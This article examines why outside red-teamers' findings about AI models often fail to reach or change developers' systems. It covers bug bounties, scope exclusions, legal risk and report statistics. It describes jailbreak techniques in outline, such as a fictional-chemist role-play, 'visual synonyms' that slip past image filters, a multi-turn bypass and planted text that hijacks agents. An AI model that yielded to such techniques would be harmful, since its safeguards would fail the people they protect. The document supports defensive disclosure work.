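# Barriers to transferring external red-team findings to AI developers

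## External red-teaming and the problem of knowledge transfer

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer. The testers try to make the system fail, for example by writing a prompt that draws out instructions for a weapon, or a web page that tricks an assistant into leaking its user's files. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

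The term "red teaming" has no settled meaning in AI. A 2023 US executive order used it to mean organised testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often with the developer's cooperation. *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) summarised a workshop for UK policymakers. Participants thought the AI community used the term loosely, and they wanted shared norms, including on how to share findings.

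OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it released the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report that red-teamers got past the filters against sexually explicit images by using "visual synonyms", words for something that merely looks like a forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release. This is the developer's own account, but it illustrates a complete transfer, in which a company learns what outsiders found and changes its product.

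An external tester who knows how to produce a failure cannot alter the model and must rely on the developer to fix it, but often the developer does not know about the failure, does not understand it, or does not agree that it matters. Management researchers call the movement of know-how from one group to another "knowledge transfer", and they were studying why it is hard long before chatbot red-teaming began.

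### What a finding contains

A finding consists of the inputs and outputs from a failure and the tester's claim about what they show. The claim matters as much as the inputs and outputs because the same output can support quite different complaints.

A flaw is model behaviour that departs from the system's stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker is involved. For example, a benefits-advice chatbot has a flaw if it gives wrong deadlines to people who write in Spanish. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker break a security property. An assistant has one if hidden text in an email can make it forward private documents to a stranger. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block, such as a role-play prompt that gets the model to explain, as a fictional chemist, how to make a nerve agent. Anthropic uses the term "universal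 jailbreak" for a technique that works reliably for any harmful question.

Usage varies between organisations, and the choice of word can decide which team reads a report and whether the tester gets paid.

### Who the outsiders are

Contracted experts get the deepest access. Ahmad and colleagues list four levels of access, from early snapshots without safeguards to the released product, and each has a drawback. Testing a snapshot shows what the model can do without safeguards, but the results may be obsolete once safeguards are added. Testing the released product examines what people actually use, but by then the public already has access to it. Contracted experts also get instructions, a testing interface and a format for reporting results, so they have some working contact with the developer's staff.

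The clearest public evidence on contract terms concerns the outside assessors who evaluate OpenAI's models before release, a group related to but distinct from external red-teamers. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors have had access to models without safeguards or to the models' written reasoning. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and submit publications for OpenAI's approval. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published, whatever an assessor discovers through an unreleased model is the company's confidential information. Outsiders with the most access are therefore the most restricted in sharing what they find, including with another developer whose model may fail in the same way.

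Public events are the main form of open red-teaming, which anyone, or a very large group, may join. Ahmad and colleagues cite the 2023 challenge run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence as one example of public testing. A participant typically uses whatever interface the organiser provides, competes for a prize at most, and has little confidential information to protect. Contact with the developer tends to go through the organiser and end with the event.

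The main difference between a bug bounty and a contract is that a bounty pays outside testers only for valid reports. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) uses a scheme from the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, that also distinguishes public programmes from invite-only ones and ongoing programmes from time-limited ones.

Developers mix these options. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty in March for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It also runs a private bounty for biological risks, where it has raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic runs its programme through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounties. The programme began as invite-only, and Anthropic promised those first participants detailed instructions and feedback. Bounty hunters mostly test released systems, though Anthropic sometimes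 has them attack safeguards it has not yet launched. Each programme's rules determine what they may publish, and much of their contact with the developer goes through the hosting platform.

Unsolicited research comes from academics, security researchers and ordinary users. They test products that anyone can buy or download, and they cover their own costs. They have signed no non-disclosure agreement, although a product's terms of service still apply to them. They may have no contact with the developer until they send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found that many AI flaw researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Some jailbreaks are posted directly to social media instead. In May 2025, Anthropic began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public platforms, at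 least those that elicit information related to biological threats, so it can learn of jailbreaks that their discoverers never reported.

### The path from discovery to a changed system

A finding has to get through seven steps before the tester can know that it made a difference.

1. Discovery. The tester produces a failure and recognises it as one. Recognition can be the harder half: Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging the risk of an output will take more expertise as models reason better in specialised fields. Poor access can also end the matter here, since a failure in a discarded snapshot may teach little about the released model.

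2. Report. The tester writes the finding up and sends it to someone who can act on it. Testers may miss the right channel, conclude that the rules exclude their finding, or fear a ban or a lawsuit. What vendors publish on these points varies, as *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) documents in a survey of 264 AI vendors' policies.

3. Triage. Staff at the developer or the bounty platform sort reports by validity, novelty and severity. Sheer volume can bury a good one. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, note that the bounty platform Bugcrowd cited a 334 percent rise in its queue over three weeks, amid a flood of low-quality AI-generated reports. Strict entry rules have casualties of their own. When the security firm GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, triagers closed the reports without a bounty because they wanted proof of exploitation,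 and getting that proof would have meant carrying out an attack. Both cases come from software security, so they show a mechanism and not its frequency at AI developers.

4. Diagnosis. The developer's engineers reproduce the failure and work out what causes it. They need to know the model, the version, the access channel and sometimes the user's location, yet Longpre and colleagues found that most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text. A full prompt may still fall short. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5. The institute's testers had built custom software that carried a bypass pattern from one turn of the conversation to the next. An engineer with the prompt but without that software would be missing part of the attack.

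5. Mitigation. The developer changes something to remove the failure or make it rarer or less harmful. It might retrain the model, or adjust a guard model, which is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Timing works against this step. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming practice, found that development is typically complete before red-teaming begins, so a finding can mean costly rework. The developer may also have no position on the behaviour. After a campaign, Ahmad and colleagues write, OpenAI's teams must decide whether an existing policy covers each example and, if none does, whether to create one or change the desired behaviour.

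6. Retest. Someone runs the original attack, and variants of it, against the changed system. A fix may catch only the exact wording in the report, or a later version may bring the failure back after everyone has stopped checking. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI used red-teamers' prompts as seeds, had GPT-4 write more like them, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or sufficiently rewrote the bad requests. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends something similar as general practice, with findings feeding into a system's ongoing verification.

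7. Feedback. The developer tells the tester what it did and why. Without this the tester cannot correct a misreading, and does not learn what a useful report looks like. Confidentiality or plain lack of staff time can stop it.

The order is not rigid. Triagers send questions back to the tester, and a failed retest reopens the diagnosis.

Public examples of the last step are rare, but METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has described one. Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, METR reviewed the company's method for estimating how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. This wasn't red-teaming, but the exchange was similar.

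METR sent 17 recommendations. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave reasons for leaving out the others. METR's table shows only eight as adopted, probably because METR rated one, a request for clear criteria for classifying a model as high-risk, as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied to that request that it had internal thresholds, but did not share them. It also asked METR to delete a reference to an unpublished draft from the public account, and METR did so. The two organisations ended with different understandings of what had changed, even with paid attention on both sides and a short list of written requests.

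### Szulanski's study of sticky knowledge

Motives are part of the problem, since companies dislike bad news before a launch and testers want money or credit. But organisational research suggests that knowledge transfer can fail even when everyone wants it to succeed, and three concepts from that research apply directly to red-teaming.

Causal ambiguity is uncertainty about which factors produced a result, and so about what to change to get a different one. A tester whose successful jailbreak combines a fictional persona, a switch into Zulu and a long preamble about safety research may not know which of these made it work. The economists Lippman and Rumelt used causal ambiguity in 1982 to explain why firms struggle to copy one another's successes.

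A weak tie is a relationship with infrequent contact and little closeness, such as the one between a one-time event participant and the engineer who later opens their report. The management scholar Morten Hansen studied such ties between units of one company.

Absorptive capacity is an organisation's ability to recognise, take in and use knowledge from outside. For example, a company can do little with a report that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa if no one who reads the report knows Hausa or medicine.

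*Exploring Internal Stickiness* (Szulanski, 1996) is the best-known attempt to weigh barriers of this kind against motivation. Szulanski studied why a practice that works well in one part of a company so often fails to spread to the rest, a difficulty he called "stickiness". He collected 271 questionnaires about 122 transfers of 38 practices in eight companies, including Chevron, Kaiser Permanente and Rank Xerox. The practices ranged from software development procedures to activity-based costing. For each transfer, he sent one questionnaire each to the unit that had the practice, the unit meant to receive it, and a third party. The response rate was 61 percent.

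The questionnaires measured nine possible barriers and five aspects of stickiness, such as delays, cost overruns and problems at each stage of the transfer. Szulanski related the two sets by canonical correlation, which finds the weights *a* and *b* that maximise the correlation between *a·X* and *b·Y*, the weighted sums of the barrier scores *X* and the stickiness scores *Y*. Because he standardised the scores, the size of a barrier's weight shows roughly how much it contributes to the combined barrier score.

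| Barrier | What it means | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient lacks absorptive capacity | Cannot value, take in or apply the practice | 0.53 |
| Causal ambiguity | Nobody can fully explain why the practice works | 0.34 |
| Arduous relationship | Communication is laborious and distant | 0.33 |
| Recipient lacks motivation | Sees little benefit in the transfer | 0.18 |
| Barren context | The wider organisation does not support transfers | 0.10 |
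| Unproven knowledge | The practice has no strong record of usefulness | 0.09 |
| Unreliable source | The recipient has grounds to doubt the source | 0.09 |
| Source lacks motivation | Sees little benefit in helping | 0.05 |
| Recipient lacks retentive capacity | Cannot turn new practices into routine | −0.25 |

The top three barriers all concern knowledge or the channel that carries it. Motivation, which managers usually blame, ranked well below them. The negative weight in the last row looks odd because it implies that recipients good at keeping routines have more trouble with transfer. Szulanski attributes this to surveying people only four to eight months after first use, when units with strong routines still had old habits to unlearn.

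The overall correlation of 0.87 should be discounted somewhat, because the method maximizes the correlation and missing answers left only 87 of the 271 observations in the main analysis. To check the effect of the missing answers, Szulanski dropped the measure with the most gaps, which raised the number of usable observations to 142. The correlation fell only to 0.84 and the top three barriers kept their order, but the smaller weights changed, and he concluded that only the three largest were stable. People who had been through a bad transfer may also have rated everything about it badly, including the barriers.

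Szulanski divided the transfer of a practice into four stages. Initiation covers everything up to the decision to transfer, and implementation runs from that decision to the first day of use. During ramp-up, the recipient fixes unexpected problems until performance is satisfactory. Integration follows, as the practice slowly becomes routine.

These stages map loosely onto the path of a finding. Discovery, reporting and triage resemble initiation; diagnosis and mitigation resemble implementation; and retesting resembles ramp-up. Integration corresponds to whether a fix survives into the next model, which is easy to forget in red-teaming. Feedback to the tester has no counterpart among his stages.

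### How far the result carries over

Szulanski studied the transfer of successful practices, which one unit can demonstrate and another tries to reproduce. External red-teamers instead report failures, which the developer needs to reproduce only once before fixing them. Fixing a failure takes knowledge that the tester usually never had.

Red-team findings are easier to transfer than business practices in one respect, because a single transcript can prove that a failure exists, whereas proving that a costing method helps may take years. But causal ambiguity is probably worse. Szulanski's sources at least performed the practice every day, while an outside tester sees inputs and outputs and often cannot tell whether the model, a guard model or the surrounding software produced the result. Szulanski expected his findings to generalise to cases where the knowledge is already in use, which does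 not describe a newly discovered failure well.

External red-team findings are harder to transfer because they must cross a company boundary. Szulanski observes that confidentiality and legal obstacles hinder internal transfers less than external ones, so his nine barriers omit both, although red-teamers run into them constantly. Motives also diverge further than they do within a company. Unlike two divisions of Chevron, a developer and an independent tester have no common owner, and the tester may gain from publishing what the developer would like to keep quiet.

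His sample also probably made motivation look less important than it is. He picked companies that had strong incentives to transfer practices and were actively trying to do so. When nearly everyone in a sample is fairly keen, differences in keenness cannot explain much. He acknowledges that he also missed most failed transfers. The equivalent in red-teaming is every finding that nobody reported or that a triager closed in a minute. We therefore can't learn much from his data about the first three steps of the path, where a large share of findings may be lost.

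Even inside firms, motivation matters more than the 1996 headline finding suggests. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports Szulanski's conclusion that motivation and the perceived reliability of the source are significant barriers in the first three stages of a transfer. Perceived reliability is a difficulty for an unknown outsider writing to a security inbox. But the magazine also reports that a highly motivated recipient can make ramp-up worse by turning away outside help or making unnecessary modifications. A developer's engineers might do the same with a jailbreak report, quickly patching the flaw in their own way without going back to the person who found it.

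The weights should not be applied to AI developers, for whom motivation very likely matters more than 0.18 against 0.53 implies. But the claim that incentives alone are not enough plausibly still holds. Doubling a bounty from $25,000 to $50,000 gives testers a reason to search harder and report what they find, but it does not help an engineer who has received a valid report and cannot work out why the attack succeeds.

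## Reporting channels, scope rules and legal risk

Reporting is the easiest step to study from outside, because companies publish most of their rules on which findings they will accept and what testers may do. But the published rules do not show how staff apply them.

### Which companies take reports

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, by Yangheran Piao, Jingjie Li and Daniel Woods of the University of Edinburgh, is the widest survey of these rules. They took 264 AI vendors from the product lists of Gartner, a market-research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which websites use to publish contact details for security reports, for each vendor's disclosure policy. Where a vendor's policy mentioned AI, they also traced earlier versions back to 2018. They compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection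 of AI failures, and with 260 academic papers.

No reporting channel was found at 96 vendors (36 percent). Forty percent ran a bug bounty, 16 percent ran an unpaid disclosure programme, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18 percent) mentioned AI risks.

These averages combine companies with very different rates. Only 8 percent of model providers had no reporting channel, compared with 68 percent of vendors of data-science and machine-learning platforms. Someone who has jailbroken a leading chatbot will therefore usually find somewhere to report it, but someone who has found a flaw in a less prominent product may not.

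Piao and colleagues classified 46 of the vendors as "proactive", 115 as "silent" and 103 as "restrictive". The last label is a little misleading, since 96 of the 103 have no reporting channel and only seven refuse AI reports outright. A "silent" vendor may still accept AI reports. The coding tool Cursor's policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company has patched one that let attackers run code by feeding instructions to its agent. A tester could not have known from the policy that Cursor would accept such a report.

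Policies that mention AI also promise researchers more. Of these, 67 percent offer some form of safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the rules, compared with 18 percent of policies that do not mention AI. Similarly, 65 percent commit to response times, compared with 31 percent. These differences probably reflect the maturity of the vendor's security team more than any effect of writing about AI, because experienced teams tend both to mention AI and to make these promises.

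The rules have been changing quickly. The first AI-related change the survey found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies made such changes in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. Piao and colleagues classed OpenAI among eight "back channel" vendors, which keep AI issues out of their formal programmes but offer another way to report them, without rewards. That classification is now out of date, because OpenAI has had a public bounty for some of those issues since March 2026.

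### What the rules exclude

A reporting channel helps only if its rules cover the finding. Piao and colleagues counted how often the policies placed each type of problem in or out of scope.

| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
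| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (confidently stated falsehoods) | 1 | 6 |

The counts are small, but they are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which vary between passages (hallucination is in scope 17 percent of the time in one and 14 percent in another). The counts also exclude private programmes, where some developers pay for jailbreaks. Still, it is clear enough that vendors reliably accept reports of problems that expose data or the vendors' own intellectual property, and are much less consistent about accepting reports on the content of the model's answers.

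Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41 percent of the public incidents in the comparison, while 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such content. Journalists and members of the public supply many of the database's entries, so it probably over-represents failures that make good stories and misses security holes that companies fix quietly. The gap is too wide for this bias to explain all of it, but one figure is a share of incidents and the other a share of vendors, so the difference between them is not a rate of lost reports.

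Vendors give several reasons for their exclusions, and some are better than others.

Seven vendors exclude expected behaviour. This is fair when they also intend that behaviour. Anthropic, for instance, does not count getting Claude to reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers) as a cybersecurity problem, and it publishes those prompts anyway. But "expected" can also mean only that engineers know models behave this way. A developer may expect its chatbot to invent a legal citation occasionally, but this is still a flaw if the developer doesn't want it to happen.

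Eight vendors cite a lack of demonstrable security impact. The project-management company Asana excludes bugs with "no measurable security impact", and Google explains that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is right as a statement about security, since a user who talks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent has not gained access to anyone else's data or account. But the people at risk are outside the system, and a security team's usual measures of severity do not cover harm to them.

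Five vendors, including Meta, exclude failures that they cannot reproduce. Engineers can hardly fix a failure they never see, and the rule also protects them from invented reports. But language models generate text partly at random, so a prompt may succeed on one run and fail on the next. An attack that works with probability *p* on each independent try succeeds at least once in *n* tries with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* = 0.02, an attacker who tries a hundred times has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while a triager who tries the same prompt three times has only a 6 percent chance of seeing it work.

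A minimum success rate is a better rule than a demand for consistency. OpenAI's safety bounty requires planted text that hijacks a user's agent to work at least half the time, which testers can check before they submit. Half is a high threshold, though. Text that succeeds one time in ten would still hijack about a hundred agents if a thousand read it.

Two vendors give the weakest reason, which is that they cannot patch the problem. In the policy that the survey examined, OpenAI argued that model issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Google said that jailbreaks may be impossible to mitigate fully. Both statements may well be true, and they justify not paying separately for every variation on the same trick, but they don't justify refusing to hear about the problem. A guard model can make a jailbreak rarer without removing its cause, and Anthropic pays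 for jailbreaks that beat its guard models so that it can improve those models. Even a developer that can do nothing yet needs to know what its product does before deciding where to release it.

Four more vendors, including GitHub, say they accept the risk because it is low, so the tester at least knows that someone has considered the issue.

Of these exclusions, the one for reports without security impact probably leaves the most safety findings with no team to receive them, although it is correct. If a tester reports that the benefits-advice chatbot gives wrong deadlines to people who write in Spanish, the security team has no attacker to stop and no expertise in benefits, so it would be right to reject the report. The tester then needs to contact a different team, but few vendors in the survey published an address for one.

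### What OpenAI and Anthropic accept in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone further than most vendors. Each now splits outside reports between several programmes with different rules.

| Programme | Accepts | Leaves out | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked agents, other harmful agent actions, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks; content-policy bypasses with no demonstrable harm | The launch announcement sets no rule |
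| OpenAI, Bio Bounty (private) | Universal jailbreaks that beat a set of biosafety questions, up to $50,000 | Everything else | The 2025 edition put all findings under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, public bug bounty (May 2026) | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Only after written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats, up to $35,000 | Technical vulnerabilities | Non-disclosure agreement, even for resolved findings |

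OpenAI's safety and security teams both triage reports to its public safety bounty and can pass them to each other's programme, so a finding submitted through the wrong form should not be lost. Other companies could easily copy this arrangement. The bounty pays modestly compared with the biological programme. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which reposts a trade-press report, puts the top reward at $7,500.

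A flaw outside the listed categories may still earn a reward, case by case, if it opens a direct path to user harm and comes with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is odd because it revives the old argument that a bounty should cover only what someone can fix, and it requires an outsider who cannot see how the system works to propose the fix.

The biological programme can be very narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered one model in the desktop version of the coding tool Codex, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT did not qualify. It also required a single prompt that would get answers to all five of its questions. Jailbreaks for other kinds of harm, such as help with stalking, fit neither the biological programme nor the public one, unless the tester can make a case for an exception.

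Jailbreaks also fall outside OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE identifiers, the standard public catalogue numbers for software vulnerabilities. The company encourages people to report safety issues through "dedicated channels" instead. A jailbreak report can therefore reach OpenAI without creating a numbered public record that others can cite or check.

Anthropic also excludes model behaviour from its public bounty, but on the same page it gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety issues and asks for enough detail to replicate them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives a different address for the same purpose. Staff may well read both, but a tester can't tell which is current. Anthropic could easily fix this by settling on one address.

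In May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid security disclosure programme to new reports and directed reporters to its bounty programme instead (Anthropic, 2026). It has also opened a HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, so biology is no longer the only field in which it formally solicits jailbreaks.

Developers' promises to reporters differ as much as their scope rules. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep the reporter updated. These promises cover potential vulnerabilities under the policy, and it is unclear whether they also cover jailbreaks reported by email. In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI promised a prompt first response, credit for the first person to report a unique vulnerability that leads to a change, and a detailed explanation whenever it downgraded a report's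 priority. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities through the bounty between April 2023 and March 2026.

Google, Microsoft and Meta were among the nine vendors that Piao and colleagues classed as "active supporters" of AI reports in 2025. Google ran a separate reward programme for abuse risks. Microsoft had changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mostly to refine its rewards, and published a severity table for AI flaws. Meta explained what would lower a payout. The three vendors still did not accept every report, as Google's position on jailbreaks and Meta's on reproducibility show.

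In the survey, 33 bounty programs published their rewards for AI vulnerabilities. Twenty used the same scale as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more for AI vulnerabilities than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less. Low pay does not seem to be the main obstacle at companies that accept AI findings. Eligibility matters more, because the large rewards go to a few severe harms. That is a defensible use of a limited budget, but testers who find a hallucination or a biased answer are left to send it to an inbox.

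### What testers risk

Many jailbreak researchers break a contract by doing their work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) points out that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers prohibited much of the activity involved in published red-teaming research, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. The developers wrote these terms to deter abuse, but they can also use them to close a researcher's account or take legal action.

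A ban is the more immediate danger, since most testers can work on a proprietary model only through an account. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image-generation company Midjourney, which suspended researchers most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, without warning or explanation, while he was testing whether it reproduced copyrighted images. He lost his subscription fees each time and had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney blocked credit cards and email addresses. Only three of the seven developers whose policies the paper compared had a visible process for appealing against enforcement.

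Fear of an account ban can change what researchers study. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks than the ones that worry them most, share results only with close contacts, or delay disclosure. Much of the work also concentrated on Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download and attack on their own machine without an account that could be banned. The team based these observations on informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, and they acknowledge that this sample leaves out everyone who was too worried to start. The conversations show that the fear exists, but they can't be used to estimate how many findings have been lost because of it.

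Two American laws add to the legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. A developer could argue that its terms of service did not authorise a jailbreak, although courts might not agree that tricking a model amounts to hacking. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Security researchers had already faced this problem and had to ask for an exemption.

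Longpre and colleagues call these risks "not theoretical", but their examples come from ordinary security research and from a copyright dispute in which OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a *New York Times* lawsuit, partly on the allegation that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather its evidence. None of the examples involves a developer suing a red-teamer. The legal danger may therefore be small in practice, but a graduate student without a lawyer has no good way to judge the risk, and that uncertainty may be enough to stop them from reporting a flaw.

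In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. That policy was about security research, and many AI findings do not concern security. In certain jurisdictions, it can also be a crime to knowingly generate certain images, even to prove that a model will produce them, and a developer cannot waive such a law.

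Testers who join a paid programme avoid much of this uncertainty, but they often give up the right to publish. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) placed every prompt, output, finding and communication under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has resolved them.

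The case for secrecy is strong while a biological jailbreak still works, because publishing it could help someone get dangerous instructions. The case is weaker after a fix, when the main remaining risk is that the same technique works on another company's model. That risk is also why the other company needs to hear about it. Anthropic promises in both its public bounty and its disclosure policy never to stop researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations, but the terms of the jailbreak programme contain no such exception.

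Even under the public bounty, Anthropic controls the timing of disclosure. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it asks them to tell no one about a vulnerability until it has confirmed in writing, and it sets no deadline for doing so. According to Longpre and colleagues, the duty of confidentiality in security usually ends after an agreed period, typically 90 days.

### Safe harbour and its critics

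Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments to reduce these risks. The first is a legal safe harbour. A developer would promise not to bring copyright claims against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, to treat their work as authorised under computer-misuse law, and to waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

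Under the second commitment, a technical safe harbour, a developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers, and would offer a transparent appeal and reinstate accounts it had suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report promptly, avoid harming users, and keep vulnerabilities confidential for the agreed period.

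Under the proposal, criminals could not gain legal protection just by calling themselves researchers. Protection depends on what a person did, which the developer or a court can examine afterwards. Someone who extracted a weapon recipe and never reported it, for example, would not qualify. A developer therefore gives up little by making the legal promise.

The answer works less well for account suspensions. During an attack, a researcher and a criminal may send identical prompts, and a developer that waits to see who files a report lets the criminal carry on. Longpre and colleagues suggest two solutions. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for their access, as the University of Michigan did when it acted as an intermediary for Meta's social media data. Or the developer could suspend first and hear appeals quickly. Vetting gives more certainty,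 but it favours people with institutional connections, and a developer might pick only friendly partners. Appeals are open to anyone, but researchers lose working time while they wait. Vetting seems better for biological or cyber attacks, where a mistake could be severe. Appeals should be enough for testing for bias or bad medical advice, which rarely looks like a crime in progress.

Anthropic's jailbreak bounty already offers something close to the vetted version. Accepted participants get free access to a dedicated copy of the model with its current safeguards, for authorised red-teaming only, so they should have less reason to fear that an automated system will mistake them for attackers. This arrangement doesn't cover someone who finds a jailbreak by accident on an ordinary account.

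An early draft of the proposal led OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the boundaries were still ambiguous.

It has had less visible effect on who judges good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge, and they criticised Anthropic and Meta for reserving "sole discretion". Anthropic still reserves it in its public bounty of May 2026. Anthropic also says it will generally presume good faith from people who follow its guidelines, which should reassure most testers. But the bounty's safe harbour covers research on vulnerabilities "in accordance with this Policy", and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. Someone who sends a jailbreak to the address Anthropic provides cannot be sure that the safe harbour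 applies. The safe harbour also rules out only legal action and does not mention account suspensions.

HackerOne's AI Research Safe Harbor is a standard text that addresses part of this problem. It covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards or provoke unintended outputs, and any company that runs a programme on the platform can adopt it. HackerOne advises that a company should not be the sole judge of good faith and should not withdraw protection retroactively. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne presents the text as building on the Justice Department's 2022 policy. The safe harbor is a private promise, so it cannot bind prosecutors or other companies.

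Adopting the text also doesn't change a programme's scope. A developer could promise not to sue anyone for finding a hallucination and still have no one to read the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), one of the texts on which HackerOne based its statement, calls for broader disclosure programmes that cover all kinds of flaws in general-purpose AI. It also proposes a standard report form and a way to pass reports between affected companies.

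The main objection to broader programmes is the work of handling the reports. A developer that invites reports of every wrong or offensive answer will receive a great many, often describing problems it already knows about and cannot soon fix. Piao and colleagues stop short of arguing that vendors should treat content safety as part of vulnerability reporting, but they recommend that vendors at least track such problems through dedicated safety channels, with data that outside researchers can study.

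Much of the cost comes from assuming that a company must pay a bounty for every report it accepts. A company can accept a report without paying for it, and it can promise an acknowledgement and legal protection without promising a fix. Anthropic's safety inbox already accepts reports without tying them to payment. Extending the three-day acknowledgement and an explicit safe harbour to everyone who writes to it would cost far less than rewarding each report, and would give the finder of the Spanish-deadline flaw somewhere to report it.

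## Turning a failed response into a usable report

Suppose the person who found the Spanish-deadline flaw now knows where to report it and sends a screenshot of the benefits chatbot giving the wrong date. The screenshot shows that the chatbot made this mistake once, but the developer still can't tell whether the chatbot misleads most people who write in Spanish or one in ten thousand. The developer would probably treat those two cases very differently.

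Developers expect some failures because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. In 2024, AI Village, which runs AI events at the DEF CON hacking conference, warned participants that a vendor could dismiss any single example of failure as statistically irrelevant.

Treating every bad output as a separate vulnerability would not work. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) point out in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* that a model that correctly refuses 99 percent of prompts for toxic text will still produce billions of toxic responses. A company required to disclose each one might have to file billions of reports about a single cause.

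A report is more useful if it distinguishes an instance, which is one bad output, from a systematic flaw, which is a tendency to fail on a describable class of inputs. An example of such a class is questions about deadlines asked in Spanish. Once engineers have the description, they know what to test and what a fix has to cover.

To show a systematic flaw, a tester has to send the exact inputs, including any earlier turns of the conversation, along with the model version and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. The developer also needs to know how many tries failed and out of how many, which of its claims the failures contradict, and who gets hurt. For the benefits chatbot, a good report might contain fifty deadline questions in Spanish and the same fifty in English, the number of wrong answers in each language, the developer's statement that the service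 covers Spanish speakers, and a note that people who miss a deadline can lose money they are owed.

If an assistant prints another user's private file, the developer should start on a fix without waiting for a failure rate. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't quantify the risk. That proof may be all a developer needs for the worst harms, but the rate matters a great deal for wrong deadlines, biased answers and most ordinary jailbreaks.

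### What a failure rate can show

A tester runs 20 prompts and three fail. The observed rate is 15 percent, but another 20 prompts might easily produce one failure or six. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it behaves well with small samples and with rates near zero:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

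Here p̂ is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tries, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. Three failures in 20 tries give an interval of about 5 to 36 percent. Thirty failures in 200 tries, the same observed rate, give about 11 to 21 percent.

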